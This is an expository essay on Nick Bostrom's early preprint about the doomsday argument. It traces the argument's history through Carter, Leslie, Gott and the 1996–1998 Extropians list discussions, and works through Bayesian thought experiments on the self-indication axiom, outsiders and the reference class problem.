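# Nick Bostrom's "Investigations into the Doomsday Argument"

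## The doomsday argument and how Bostrom came to write about it

*Investigations into the Doomsday Argument* (1996) is an early paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics. It is about the doomsday argument, which treats our place in the order of human births as evidence about how long humanity will last. About 60 billion humans had been born by the 1990s. If our species survives and spreads, trillions more will follow and we are among the earliest people ever to live, whereas our position is unremarkable if humanity dies out soon. Defenders infer that an early end is more probable than we would otherwise think. Bostrom set out to write a critique, but the finished paper does not refute the argument, though it raises a serious doubt about which observers the argument should count.

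### Urns and birth ranks

The reasoning is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A hypothesis has a prior probability before you take the evidence into account and a posterior probability afterwards. For two rival hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a piece of evidence $e$, the theorem gives

$$\frac{P(H_1\mid e)}{P(H_2\mid e)}=\frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}\times\frac{P(e\mid H_1)}{P(e\mid H_2)}$$

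The updated odds of $H_1$ against $H_2$ are the starting odds multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is if $H_1$ is true than if $H_2$ is.

Bostrom introduces the argument with two urns. One holds ten balls and the other a million, and the balls in each are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. You know this, but not which urn is which. You draw a ball at random from the left urn, and it is number 7. The chance of that was one in ten if the left urn is the small one and one in a million if it is the large one, a ratio of 100,000. If you started with even odds, they are now 100,000 to 1 in favor of the small urn, and the posterior probability that the left urn holds ten balls is 0.99999. The inference depends on how much more likely a 7 is from the small urn than from the large one, so it holds even though any particular ball is unlikely. You might also have drawn number 5,000, which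 would have ruled the small urn out.

The doomsday argument puts people in place of the balls. A person's birth rank is their place in the order of all human births, about 60 billion for anyone alive around the year 2000. In *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of his later book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) compares two hypotheses, that 200 billion humans will ever have lived or that 200 trillion will. In the example, your ordinary knowledge of wars, plagues and asteroids leads you to give the smaller total a prior of 5% and the larger one 95%. If you can treat yourself as a random draw from all humans, the probability of having exactly your rank is one in 200 billion on the smaller total and one in 200 trillion on the larger, so your rank is 1,000 times as likely on the smaller total. The prior odds of 5 to 95 become 5,000 to 95, or about 53 to 1, which gives the smaller total a posterior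 of about 98%.

Two hypotheses are a simplification, and Kopf, Krtouš and Page (1994), in *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?*, give the rule for any number of them. Write $N$ for the total number of humans and $N_0$ for your own rank. Then for every $N$ at least as large as $N_0$,

$$P(N\mid N_0)\propto \frac{P(N)}{N}$$

The rule penalises larger possible totals more heavily, so it always shifts probability towards smaller ones, but the final probabilities also depend on the initial ones. Someone who initially gave the 200 billion hypothesis one chance in 100,000 would still give it only about 1% after the same calculation.

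The arithmetic is easy, but as Bostrom remarks in the chapter, the argument is more than the calculation. The whole difficulty is whether you may treat yourself as a random draw.

### Carter, Nielsen, Leslie and Gott

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter thought of the argument first but did not publish it. Carter (2022) recalls in *Doomsday Revisited* that he presented it at a meeting in Cambridge about forty years earlier. He had assumed that population doubled every 35 years or so. Under steady doubling, past lives are only about as numerous as present ones, so a future of comparable size leaves room for just a few more generations. United Nations estimates then showed him that the doubling time had itself been halving with each doubling, and that the number of people who had ever lived was more like ten times the living population. He revised his forecast to a less pessimistic one of something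 like 100 billion future lives, which could mean a few crowded generations and then a catastrophe, or a much smaller population lasting a long time.

The philosopher John Leslie had heard rumours of Carter's idea from the physicist Frank Tipler. According to *The Doomsday Argument*, Leslie was the first to state it clearly in print, in 1989, and later wrote more than a dozen papers and a book about it, *The End of the World* (1996). The physicist Holger Nielsen developed his own variant. In his chapter, Bostrom dates this variant to 1981 and says Tipler may have influenced Nielsen too, whereas Hanson (1998), in *Critiquing the Doomsday Argument*, cites a 1989 physics article on the number of fermion generations.

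The calculation above uses Leslie's version of the argument. He holds that, lacking evidence to the contrary, you should think of your position as "fairly typical rather than highly untypical". He also insists that you first estimate the risks from what you know of the world (your priors), and only then make the shift. He therefore doesn't predict a date for doomsday, and someone who began very confident of humanity's survival may remain fairly confident. In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) reports that he first put the risk of extinction within five centuries at about 5%, then raised it to 40% after considering the dangers in light of the argument. That multiplies the odds by about thirteen, far less than the factor of a thousand in Bostrom's example. Leslie took the result as a reason to work harder at reducing the dangers.

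The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott found the argument independently, in a version that apparently needs no priors. Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, assumes that if nothing is special about when you observe something, your observation falls at a random point between its beginning and its end. There is then a 95% chance that between 2.5% and 97.5% of its lifetime has passed, which means that its remaining lifetime will be between 1/39 and 39 times its current age. Gott's examples include the Berlin Wall, which was eight years old when he first saw it in 1969, and Stonehenge, which was about 3,868 years old. For humanity, the method has to count births instead of years, because population has grown. With 60 billion past births, it gives a range of 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births. Gott estimates the total lifetime of our species at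 between 0.2 million and 8 million years.

Bostrom's main complaint is that Gott's rule ignores everything else you know. He imagines a terrorist with explosives in his truck and a plan to blow up Stonehenge tonight. By Gott's rule, this man should still be 97.5% sure that the stones will stand for about another century. Kopf and colleagues report that Gott later explained he had been using a particular "vague" prior, equivalent to letting $P(N)$ fall off as $1/N$. With that prior, their formula makes the posterior fall off as $1/N^2$, and the probability that the total will exceed forty times the present count is 1/40, or 2.5%, which matches Gott's upper limit exactly. Gott's version is therefore Leslie's with one prior fixed in advance. Such a prior might suit someone who knows only a thing's age, but we know much more than that about humanity.

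### The Extropians discussion of 1996

Bostrom took up the doomsday argument on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum started in 1991. Its subscribers expected technology to lift the limits on human life and intelligence, and they argued at length about nanotechnology, space settlement and uploading minds into computers. The argument mattered to people with such hopes because it concludes that the future holds few humans.

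On 14 November 1996 the programmer Hal Finney asked the list, in *Midpoint of history?* (Finney, 1996), whether the argument made sense to anyone. He had met it only in passing, in an essay by Robin Hanson on the "Great Filter", Hanson's name for whatever stops most planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. Finney apologised for not having read the originals and summarised the argument as he understood it. A person chosen at random will, on average, have as many people living after him as before him. If we are such people, and so many of those who have ever lived are alive now, then humanity is near its end.

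Finney thought this argument was weak. Nobody had selected him at random, and he was not even typical of his own time, since he lived in one of the world's richest countries and had attended some of its finest schools. He would also be living out his life in the 1990s whether or not the human race destroyed itself a few years later, so the fact that he was alive could not favour either outcome. The physicist Freeman Dyson resisted the doomsday argument in *Nature* the same year, on grounds that Carter (2004), in *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, considers much the same. Carter replies that anyone who gives prior probability only to the position he actually occupies makes Bayes' rule redundant by drawing an artificial line between himself and comparable observers.

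That leaves open who counts as comparable, which Finney had also asked about. He wanted to know what the sampling pool is. If humans are about to become something posthuman, perhaps the argument correctly predicts the end of the human race, and the "end" is only a change of stage. He saw no way to tell how big a change it would take, and concluded that if there was no answer, the argument was invalid.

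Finney also suggested a way to accept the argument's terms without concluding that humanity will end soon. If humanity lives forever and spends much of its time simulating its own past, the average person should belong to the era that is simulated most. Finney guessed that this would be the passage from cavemen to posthuman gods, and particularly the moments when people such as the Extropians were first discussing what was coming.

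Bostrom (1996), in *Re: Midpoint of history?*, answered on 21 November. He thought that Leslie had already dealt with the sampling pool, or reference class, which is the set of observers from which you regard yourself as a random sample. In his view, you can choose any reference class you like, so you can consider your position in *Homo sapiens* or in all intelligent life descended from humans, depending on which you care about. He gave up this free choice in the paper itself. He also corrected Finney's summary, saying that the argument does not imply that we should expect as many people after us as before us. He was right about Leslie's version, in which the forecast depends on the prior, but Finney's midpoint is closer to Gott's version.

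Bostrom was more dismissive of the simulations. He wrote that it was naive to suppose posthumans would want to watch us trim our fingernails over and over. And if they did, he argued, it would be efficient for many of them to watch the same run, so viewers would still outnumber simulated people and we would still have to explain why we are not viewers. The first objection is a guess about posthuman taste, and the second works only if each run has more viewers than simulated people. A run that included everybody in our era would need billions of viewers. Bostrom ended by mentioning that he was trying to write a critique of the doomsday argument, which he would gladly send to anyone interested.

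Hanson joined in on 3 December. In *Midpoint of history?*, Hanson (1996) granted that seeing a certain population history up to your own moment must tell you something, but he was not sure what. He complained that neither Gott nor Leslie had put together a precise Bayesian model that implied their conclusions, and he saw "a good opening here for some careful thinking". Kopf and colleagues had written out a Bayesian model two years before, though neither Hanson nor Bostrom mentioned it in these messages. Hanson also pointed out that Finney's view of the simulations assumed a final godlike level at which development stops, and he asked what would happen if we just keep growing.

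By 5 December Finney had got hold of Leslie's book, and he wrote twice that day. His first message, *Re: Midpoint of history?* (Finney 1996), looked for a populous future compatible with the argument. If most population growth comes from uploaded minds copying themselves, then almost everyone who ever lives will remember the decades around 2000, so it is no surprise to find oneself living through them. He was not certain that this worked, because a defender of the argument could still ask why we are conscious at this early point in our lives and not later, when there are more of us.

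That evening, Finney (1996) took the other side in *Re: MATH: Weird probability arguments*. A subscriber had objected that someone had to live in the twentieth century if anyone was to reach the twenty-first, and that "we" are simply those people. Finney said he had reacted in much the same way, but explained that the objection fails because we often do treat ourselves as random. Suppose you know that one blood type predominates in a country but not which one. If you learn that yours is O positive, you have some reason to think that O positive is the common type. The inference is good even though some people have the rare type and you might be one of them.

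He then described two timelines. In one, more than 99.99999% of all humans belong to era 1 and the rest to era 2. In the other, 60% belong to era 1 and 40% to era 2. You do not know which timeline you are in, but you learn that you belong to era 2. If you began with even odds, you should now favour the 60–40 timeline by at least four million to one. This is the same calculation as in the urn example, with galactic expansion in place of the million balls. The blood-type example is a fair answer to Finney's complaint that nobody had picked him at random. But it does not help settle who belongs in the sampling pool, because in that example everyone already agrees on who is in the population.

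### When Bostrom wrote the paper

Bostrom eventually stopped believing in his critique. In *Re: Objection to the Doomsday Argument?*, sent to the list in August 1998, he described the objection he once thought refuted the argument: you are more likely to find yourself in a universe the more people it contains, and this undoes the shift. On second thought, he wrote, "there turned out to be big problems with it". In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (1997), he had likewise admitted that he used to consider the argument flawed and thought he could explain why, but was no longer so certain.

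On 13 July 1997 Bostrom returned to the list with a finished text. In *The Doomsday argument* (Bostrom, 1997), he told subscribers that the argument could refute the core of transhumanism, the view, shared by most of them, that technology can carry people far beyond their present biological limits. He linked to a paper he had "recently written".

The surviving web copy of that paper nevertheless has the year 1996 in its header. Bostrom cannot have finished it that year, since he was still trying to write it in late November. He mentions the reader being alive in 1997 and cites lectures that the philosopher Derek Parfit gave in London in March 1997. He could have added these details in a later revision, but even without them, the messages of November 1996 and July 1997 place the paper between those dates. Bostrom himself lists it as "1997a" in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, and Hanson lists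 it as a 1998 technical report. The 1996 in the header may be the year he started.

Other parts of the header are certainly later. The header lists Bostrom in Yale's philosophy department, although his messages of 1997 and 1998 came from the London School of Economics, and a note refers readers to *Anthropic Bias*, which was published in April 2002.

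## The preprint's case for a probability shift, and two ways to weaken it

In the preprint, Bostrom compares two hypotheses: FEW, that few people will ever have existed, and MANY, that many will. He argues that learning your birth rank must shift the odds towards FEW, then looks for hidden assumptions in that argument. The shift could weaken or disappear if either of two assumptions in the simple calculation is false. The first is that there are no observers except the people whose number is in question. The second is that your existence alone is no evidence about how many observers there are.

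### The amnesia chamber

Suppose you are in an isolation chamber and do not know your birth rank. Given everything else you know, FEW and MANY are equally probable. If you learned that your rank was higher than the total number of people in FEW, you would know that MANY was true. Learning instead that your rank was low enough to fit both hypotheses must therefore raise the probability of FEW. Otherwise, learning your rank could lower the probability of FEW but never raise it, and someone with such beliefs would accept a set of bets that was certain to lose money.

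The proof is short. Let $e$ be the evidence that your rank fits both hypotheses. If FEW is true, $e$ is certain. If MANY is true, some people have ranks too high for FEW, so $P(e\mid \text{MANY})$ is less than 1. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{MANY}\mid e)}{P(\text{FEW}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{MANY})}{P(\text{FEW})}\times P(e\mid \text{MANY})<\frac{P(\text{MANY})}{P(\text{FEW})}$$

This establishes the direction of the shift but not its size, which still depends on treating your rank as a random draw. If you do, the evidence favors a total of 200 billion over 200 trillion by a factor of 1,000, whether you use your exact rank or only the fact that you are among the first 200 billion.

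One could object that we are not in the chamber and have always known roughly when we live. Bostrom replies that it does not matter when you got the evidence, only whether you have taken it fully into account. Someone who estimated humanity's prospects before hearing of the doomsday argument did not realise that their birth rank was relevant, and should now correct for that.

This is clearly right for ordinary urns. In his doctoral thesis, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, Bostrom (2000) imagines a Mr. Jonas who draws number 7 in the urn game and insists that the odds are still even. If Jonas had known before he looked that he was drawing from the ten-ball urn, he would have given a 7 a one in ten chance, and he has no good reason to use another figure now.

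The test works for Jonas because we know exactly what his ignorance would have been like. Ignorance of your birth rank is harder to imagine. A person who could not tell whether they lived in the Stone Age or in a galactic civilisation would also have to be ignorant of many other things, some of which might be relevant to how long humanity will last. In the preprint, Bostrom thought that nothing essential depended on the amnesia. By the time of the thesis, he saw "significant disanalogies" between the doomsday argument and the cases in which this reasoning plainly works, and he considered the support from those cases inconclusive until somebody dealt with those differences.

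The chamber example also doesn't settle what the odds should be before you learn your rank, because the even odds are an assumption of the story. If your existence already favours MANY, the shift towards FEW starts from a lower probability of FEW and may not raise it to an alarming level.

### The four buildings

Bostrom explores this possibility with a thought experiment involving 303 people. An experimenter puts them to sleep and carries them at random to windowless rooms in four buildings of 100 floors each. Three of the buildings get one person on every floor, and the fourth gets one person on each of its first three floors only. The experimenter then throws a four-sided die to choose a building and wakes everyone in it.

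Suppose an onlooker draws a name at random from the list of people in the chosen building and learns that the person is on the second floor. Before the draw, the odds that the die chose a 100-person building were 3 to 1. The chance of drawing the person on the second floor is 1/100 in a 100-person building and 1/3 in the small one. Multiplying the odds by these chances, as in the doomsday calculation, gives new odds of 3/100 to 1/3, or 9 to 100, so the probability of a 100-person building is now about 8%.

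Suppose you are one of the sleepers and you wake up. Of the 303 participants, 300 are in 100-person buildings, and each participant had the same chance of being in the building selected by the die roll. You should therefore be 99% sure that you are in a 100-person building. You then come to a window and discover that you are on the second floor. Four participants are on second floors, and three of them are in 100-person buildings, so the probability falls to 75%.

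Seeing the floor does shift the probability, from 99% to 75%, but this only undoes the increase that came from waking up. Before the throw, the chance that the die would select a 100-person building was already 75%. The onlooker gets a different answer because her draw was certain to produce someone from the selected building, whatever its size. You were in your room before the experimenter threw the die, and the selection of your building suggests that it holds many people.

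The experimenter has left a note by the window, offering a bet. In the web text, whoever signs it wins $100 if they are in a 100-person building and pays $1,000 if they are not. These terms must be backwards, since a person who believed the 8% figure would never sign. With the terms reversed, that person signs, expecting to gain about $9, whereas someone who believes the 75% figure would expect to lose $725. The reversed terms also produce the experimenter's profit as Bostrom states it, $8,700 every four days. On average, the die picks a 100-person building on three days out of four, and over those three days a total of nine people on the lowest floors lose $1,000 each. On the other day, three people win $100 each.

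The buildings stand for possible worlds, the sleepers for possible people, and those who wake for the people who actually live. The 3 to 1 odds stand for the prior probability that humanity will still exist after 2150. If the comparison is fair, you end with the probability you had before you considered either your existence or your birth rank, so the doomsday argument doesn't change it.

### God's coin tosses

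According to Bostrom, Leslie seemed to accept the comparison, provided that the experiment takes place only once. Another thought experiment explains this proviso, which sounds arbitrary. A machine called "God", which does not count as an observer, tosses a fair coin. It creates ten people if the coin lands heads and one person if it lands tails. Nobody else exists, and each person is kept apart from the others. You find yourself alive. Is heads now more probable than tails?

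If God tossed the coin a thousand times, about 5,500 people would exist, about 5,000 of them because of heads. You would have no idea which of these people you were, so you should be about 90% sure that you came from a heads toss. Leslie agreed, but he thought a single toss was different because only one group ever exists. The members of the other group are merely possible, and merely possible people don't observe anything. You could only have found yourself alive, so in Leslie's view being alive gives you no evidence about how the coin landed.

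Bostrom answered that what matters is how many people exist however the coin lands (the outsiders), not the number of tosses. Suppose a thousand humans already exist, and God tosses a coin once, adding ten more people if it lands heads or one more if it lands tails. If you learn that you owe your existence to the toss, you have learned something true of about 1% of people if the coin landed heads and about 0.1% if it landed tails, so heads is now about ten times as probable as tails. Earth has billions of outsiders, so anyone who woke up in one of the four buildings should reason as Bostrom described even if the experiment happened only once. For the same reason, the experiment is a poor model of humanity unless there are observers other than humans.

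### How much outsiders weaken the shift

The simple form of the doomsday calculation therefore requires that there be no outsiders. Bostrom derived a "generalised" formula for cases with outsiders, but the surviving web copy is missing the images that contained the mathematics. The reconstruction below covers the simplest case, with one toss of a fair coin.

Heads creates $m$ people and tails creates $f$, where $f$ is the smaller number, and $R$ outsiders exist either way. You learn that the toss created you and that you are among the first $f$ people it created, a position that exists on both outcomes. If you are a random draw from everyone, the probability of this is $f/(R+m)$ on heads and $f/(R+f)$ on tails. Since the two outcomes started out equally probable,

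$$P(\text{heads}\mid \text{created early})=\frac{R+f}{2R+m+f}$$

With $m=10$ and $f=1$, the probability of heads is 9% if there are no outsiders, 35% if there are ten, and 49.8% if there are a thousand. As the number of outsiders grows, the shift shrinks and the probability approaches one half.

If the prior odds are not even, the same reasoning multiplies the odds of the larger group by $(R+f)/(R+m)$. For human totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion, that factor is 1/1,000 without outsiders. Adding 200 billion extraterrestrials raises it to only about 1/500, and adding 200 trillion raises it to about one half. Over most of this range the factor grows roughly in proportion to $R$, which fits Bostrom's remark to the Extropians list in August 1998 that the argument weakens in proportion to the number of existing alien civilisations.

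What you know about the outsiders also matters. In *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom supposes that there are a million civilisations of 200 billion people each and a million of 200 trillion each, and that you do not know which kind ours is. If you start with a 5% probability that ours is small, taking into account that you are human reduces this to about 0.005%, because a large civilisation contains a thousand times as many of the people you might have been. Your early birth rank is then a thousand times as probable in a small civilisation as in a large one, which brings you back to 5%. But if you only suspect that extraterrestrials exist and have no idea what fraction of their civilisations are small, the doomsday argument survives, because your early position is then a reason to think that small civilisations are more common than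 you had supposed, and so that ours is more likely to be small.

These civilisations must actually exist, not just be possible. On 14 July 1997, a subscriber to the Extropians list took Bostrom to be describing two human races, one doomed and one not. In a second message under the heading *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom replied that if a brief race and a long-lasting one both existed, the argument would fail, because you would probably belong to the long-lasting one. Leslie rejects the no-outsider requirement altogether, which Bostrom considers a mistake. Even if Bostrom is right, the requirement offers little reassurance for now, because nobody knows whether extraterrestrial civilisations exist, let alone how long they last.

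### The self-indication axiom

With enough outsiders, your probability returns to your prior. You can get the same result without any outsiders if you assume that being an observer gives you some reason to believe that the world contains many observers. The intuition is that a populous world has more "slots" for you to be born into. Bostrom named this assumption, which lay behind the critique he had abandoned, the self-indication axiom (SIA). In a note he suggests it would be enough to assume, more weakly, that the world is more likely *a priori* to contain many observers than few.

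Applied to God's single toss, SIA makes heads ten times as probable as tails before you know anything except that you exist. If you then learn that you were the first person created, this is certain on tails and has a chance of one in ten on heads, so the odds become even again. The cancellation is exact for any set of hypotheses. Let $P(n)$ be the prior probability that $n$ observers will ever exist. SIA multiplies it by $n$, and the chance of having your particular rank among $n$ people is $1/n$, so for every $n$ large enough to include you

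$$P(n\mid \text{you exist, with your rank})\propto n\,P(n)\times\frac{1}{n}=P(n)$$

Bostrom credits the idea to the philosopher of physics Dennis Dieks, who published it in 1992, and credits Kopf and colleagues with proving that the effects cancel exactly. They illustrate the cancellation with two roads, one with few houses and the other with many. If you pick a house at random from both roads together, it is probably on the road with more houses. But if you learn that it is the fifth house from the north end, the two roads are equally probable, because each has exactly one house in that position. Kopf and colleagues claim that the doomsday argument is unnecessary if you start with the probability of a human history of a given length, without assuming that the history contains you, which they consider the more basic starting point. They do not claim that this proves the argument wrong.

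Dieks (2001) calls the doomsday argument "formally valid, but ineffective", because it only relates posterior probabilities to prior ones and does not determine what either should be. Bostrom agrees, in his annotated web list of papers, *The Doomsday Argument*, that one can always choose priors that make the posteriors normal. But he thinks anyone who does so is relying on SIA, even if, like Dieks, they would deny it.

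Anyone who accepts SIA must also apply the doomsday shift. Most people apply neither and end up with the same probabilities as someone who applies both. Bostrom compares applying only one to stopping in the middle of a street, where you will be run over, although you would be safe on either pavement. He considers whether it might be better to teach people that SIA is unsound, since they tend not to make the doomsday shift anyway. But whether that would be better has no bearing on whether SIA is true.

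### Bets and right answers

The preprint has four arguments about SIA, two of them in its favour. The more interesting of those two uses a principle about betting. If people have the same priors, preferences and standards of rationality, and the same information except for facts about who they are, there should be no bet between them that they all expect to gain from. Bostrom thought it would be "pretty damning" for the doomsday argument to violate this principle.

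Adding a bookmaker to God's single toss produces a violation. People who reject SIA seem to have no reason to think heads more probable than tails, so they will bet on tails at slightly better than even odds. The bookmaker should be glad to offer everybody this bet, since he will collect from ten people if the coin landed heads and pay only one if it landed tails. Both sides expect to gain, although they know the same things about the coin.

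The calculation mistakenly leaves out the bookmaker's own position. He is one of eleven people if the coin landed heads and one of two if it landed tails. Finding that he is the bookmaker is therefore evidence for tails, and his probability of heads should be 2/13, or about 15%. The people created by the toss should count the bookmaker too. They make up ten elevenths of all people if the coin landed heads and half if it landed tails, so their odds for heads are 20 to 11, a probability of about 65%.

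The two sides still assign different probabilities to heads, but they agree on the fair odds for the bet, so there are no odds at which both expect to gain. The bookmaker's odds for heads are 2 to 11, but he will have ten times as many bets to settle if the coin lands heads as if it lands tails, so his fair odds are also 20 to 11. The argument still fails if the groups are larger. If the toss creates either ten billion people or one billion, the bookmaker's presence hardly affects their probabilities, but his own probability of heads falls to about 9%, and the fair odds for both sides are practically even.

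In the preprint, Bostrom used numerical checks to extend this result to other group sizes. The thesis gives an algebraic proof for one toss with any number of bookmakers and outsiders. It also covers a bookmaker who bets against just one member of the group. That member must allow for the fact that she was more likely to be chosen for the bet if the group was small, which lowers her probability to the bookmaker's 15%. In *Observer-Relative Chances in Anthropic Reasoning?* (1999), Bostrom accepts that chances can depend on the observer in an interesting way, and the thesis explains why this need not be paradoxical. The bookmaker and the others have different evidence about the coin, because each person knows whether he or she is the bookmaker.

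People who accept SIA pass the same test. Both sides then regard 10 to 1 for heads as fair. The betting principle therefore favors neither SIA nor its denial.

The other argument in favour of SIA is that accepting it produces more correct beliefs. If everyone in God's experiment accepts SIA and guesses heads, ten people are right if the coin landed heads, and one is wrong if it landed tails. If they all guess at random, an average of five people are right on heads and half a person on tails. Bostrom objects that the number of other people who would be right if they reasoned as you do is irrelevant to how likely humanity is to die out soon. He imagines a king who will spread true beliefs among his subjects if you believe that his first child will be a son, and false ones if you believe it will be a daughter. You might then have reason to make yourself believe it will be a son, but that wouldn't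 make a son more probable. The advantage also depends on counting the number of people who are right. If you count the share instead, guessing heads does no better on average than guessing at random, because everyone is right half the time and wrong the other half.

### Infinity and coincidence

Leslie objects that SIA makes you certain that there are infinitely many observers. SIA favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers, so any hypothesis with infinitely many will overwhelm all the finite ones unless its prior is zero. In the amnesia chamber, you do not have the knowledge of your birth rank that might offset this effect, so you would have to be certain of an infinite population even if you knew that the process which created the observers was extremely unlikely to produce one. The proof of exact cancellation avoids the problem only by assuming an upper limit on the number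 of observers.

Bostrom thought this objection very serious but not conclusive. Defenders of SIA could try to discount very large shifts, though he did not see how to do this without violating basic Bayesian principles. They could accept the conclusion, perhaps following the philosopher David Lewis, who held that all possible worlds exist. Or they could point out that infinities cause trouble throughout probability and decision theory, so SIA is not alone in having this problem. He rejected the reply that in practice we always know our approximate rank, because the question is whether SIA is true, not whether it is a convenient rule of thumb.

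SIA has similar results with finite numbers, which weakens the reply that infinities are always troublesome. In a later example, Bostrom gives heads a prior probability of one in a thousand, but heads would create a million observers and tails would create one. SIA makes you about 99.9% sure of heads before you learn anything about your place among the observers. Bostrom develops the same worry in his story of the Presumptuous Philosopher, who settles a question in physics by counting observers.

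The last argument draws on Derek Parfit. A coincidence needs two independent things. When you discover in the amnesia chamber that your rank is very low, the two things are you and that rank, and as far as you knew they might not have gone together. Under SIA, you draw a conclusion from the fact that you exist, but there is no second thing. If you had not existed, nobody would have been there to select you as the sample. In a passage that Kopf and colleagues quote, Leslie had similarly objected that it seems wrong to treat ourselves as if we had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied".

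For SIA to be right, Bostrom says, someone would have to put descriptions of all possible observers into an urn, draw one, and check whether that observer exists. If the observer did exist, we would have reason to think that the world contains many observers. But we did not learn of our own existence this way. The comparison also explains why outsiders matter so much. When they exist, you might have turned out to be one of them, so finding that you are not is informative. SIA requires you to reason similarly about people who never exist.

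Bostrom found this argument persuasive but too loosely stated to refute SIA. A defender can reply that how probable your existence is on each hypothesis does not depend on whether you could have observed the alternative, and that the argument from coincidence largely assumes the opposite rather than proving it. Still, Bostrom thought the case against SIA was stronger on balance. He allowed that someone might accept SIA if they had overriding reasons to think the doomsday argument false and saw no other way to avoid it. But he thought they would then need to give the doomsday argument's defenders good replies about infinity and coincidence.

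## Which observers count, and the debate of 1997 and 1998

SIA and the outsiders both matter because of how many observers there are, and the word "people" does not settle who counts as an observer. No sharp line separates early humans from the apes before them, or later humans from the descendants or intelligent machines that may replace them. Finney had raised the same difficulty on the Extropians list in 1996.

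### Oak trees and washing machines

Leslie had shown that some of this vagueness is harmless. If an urn holds balls in many shades of pink and red, you can choose which shades to call red, as long as you apply the same rule to your estimates and to the ball you draw. Likewise, you can ask how many blue-eyed humans there will be and use figures for blue-eyed humans. But Bostrom argues that you cannot forecast the combined number of oaks and humans by treating yourself as a random draw from both, because you could not have been an oak.

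A reference class can also be too narrow. You are one of the very first humans born on or after your date of birth, but that would be true however long humanity lasted. The mistake is defining the class by reference to yourself. Bostrom illustrates this with an example about a washing machine.

Suppose the machine is equally likely to stop at any moment in the hour after you start it. You look in after 15 minutes and find it running. You have learned only that it did not stop in the first 15 minutes, so the chance that it will still be running half an hour later is 15/45, or one third. Now suppose a computer reads the machine's hidden timer and sends you to look at a random moment during the run. You are certain to find the machine running, so only the time on the clock is informative. If the computer sends you after 2 minutes and 5 seconds, a short run becomes more probable, and the chance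 that the machine will stop within the next ten minutes is about 52%, compared with 17% if you had looked in at that time without being sent.

The chance of a stop in the next thirty seconds is about 6%, because the computer chose a moment from the whole run. If you measured your arrival from the two-minute mark, you would seem to have come only five seconds into the interval, and treating that as a random position would wrongly put the chance at about 30%. Bostrom's rule of thumb is therefore that you should not define the reference class, openly or covertly, in terms of yourself.

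Leslie, following a suggestion of Carter's, thought this rule unnecessary, because someone born with a full knowledge of history would have given a tiny prior probability to humanity's ending in the week of their birth. Even a large shift would not make them expect it. Bostrom replies that the size of the shift depends on which class you choose, while the prior stays the same. Suppose that 130 million people are born each year, and compare extinction at the end of this week with extinction a century from now. For a baby born this week, counting all humans multiplies the odds of the earlier date by about 1.2, while counting only humans born from this week onwards multiplies them by about 5,000. A single prior cannot compensate for both shifts. You could choose a new number for each class to get the right answer every time, but these numbers would not be priors, and the calculation would be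 pointless. Leslie is right that the baby should not expect extinction that week, but this does not justify using the narrow class.

### Five candidates

These limits still leave open which thinking beings belong in the class. Bostrom lists five possibilities:

- those who actually think about the doomsday argument
- those who could understand it if someone explained it to them
- those who have some idea of their place in human history
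- those who are aware of themselves
- those who are conscious

All five are matters of degree, and people also differ in how long they live and how much of that time they spend thinking about the argument. Bostrom therefore proposes counting episodes instead of individuals. If the class is those who think about the argument, each moment that anyone spends thinking about it is one member. The earlier results about outsiders still hold as long as everyone's life contains about the same number of episodes, because only the ratios matter. But the proposal leaves open whether a moment of intense consciousness should count for more than a drowsy one, or clear thought for more than muddled thought.

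The choice of which observers count can change the conclusion. If only people who think about the Doomsday Argument count, the conclusion may be just that people will stop thinking about it, which could happen because they die out or because they lose interest.

Bostrom also wondered whether there is any fact about which reference class is right. If there isn't, a defender would have to say that one class is correct although nothing determines which. Our idea of rationality would be precise enough to exclude oaks and self-centred classes, but no more precise. Bostrom found this implausible. A defender could perhaps accept it if every class gave roughly the same forecast, but with some classes the forecast is a future without people, and with others it is only a future without interest in the doomsday argument.

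Bostrom concluded that the argument "has so far withstood all attempts at refutation". He saw no way to keep the basics of Bayesian reasoning without making some shift in probability. But he also thought that nobody could say even approximately what the argument's conclusion was, because nobody knew why one reference class should be preferred to another. This gave him a further reason to suspect the argument. He wanted the reference class problem solved as soon as possible, since a solution would show either where the argument goes wrong or what conclusion it supports.

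### Looking for loopholes

Bostrom's warning to transhumanists in *The Doomsday Argument* drew replies from the list in July 1997. Patrick Wilken, a subscriber, objected that someone has to come first. By the same logic, he wrote, a bystander at the launch pad could have told Neil Armstrong that he would probably die before he reached the moon, because many people had died and nobody had yet been there. Bostrom answered that the bystander's reasoning was ordinary induction, and that Armstrong had stronger evidence because he knew he was boarding a spacecraft. Strong independent evidence that humanity will last could also outweigh the doomsday argument, but he thought we have none.

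Carl Feynman, another subscriber, found a loophole in the list of classes. Hardly anyone before the last century or so knew their approximate place in human history. He suggested that if the class consists of people who do know this, the argument may show that everyone will probably forget their history at some time between 2010 and 3000. Bostrom thought this was interesting and agreed that the question of which class to use would become pressing if the argument held up.

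The discussion resumed in August 1998 with more attempts of this kind. One subscriber proposed that if people lived much longer and had fewer children, we could be halfway through all human births and still have billions of years to go. Bostrom replied that we should arguably count observer-moments, in which case long lives help very little. Finney suggested that we are special because we live just after the discovery of the doomsday argument, a period every species that discovers it must pass through. Bostrom pointed out that this means choosing the class of observers who know about the argument, and that there may be many later observers who have never heard of it.

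For the transhumanists, the important question was whether posthumans belong in the same class as biological humans. If they do, the fact that you are a biological human suggests that posthumans will never vastly outnumber us. Bostrom called the question "a deep problem" and suspected there might be a loophole if posthumans are fundamentally different.

### Change instead of doom

Hanson spent a day reading Leslie's book, Bostrom's paper and two other papers, and on 14 August he reported that he was "pretty negative" about the argument. Like Finney in 1996, Hanson thought that even if the argument was valid, it predicted change, not necessarily doom. He also thought the phrase "like us" was biased, because it isn't fair to pick the most recent big increase in intelligence and then count everything at least as smart as we are. He argued that if we leave out less intelligent creatures, we should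 leave out more intelligent ones as well.

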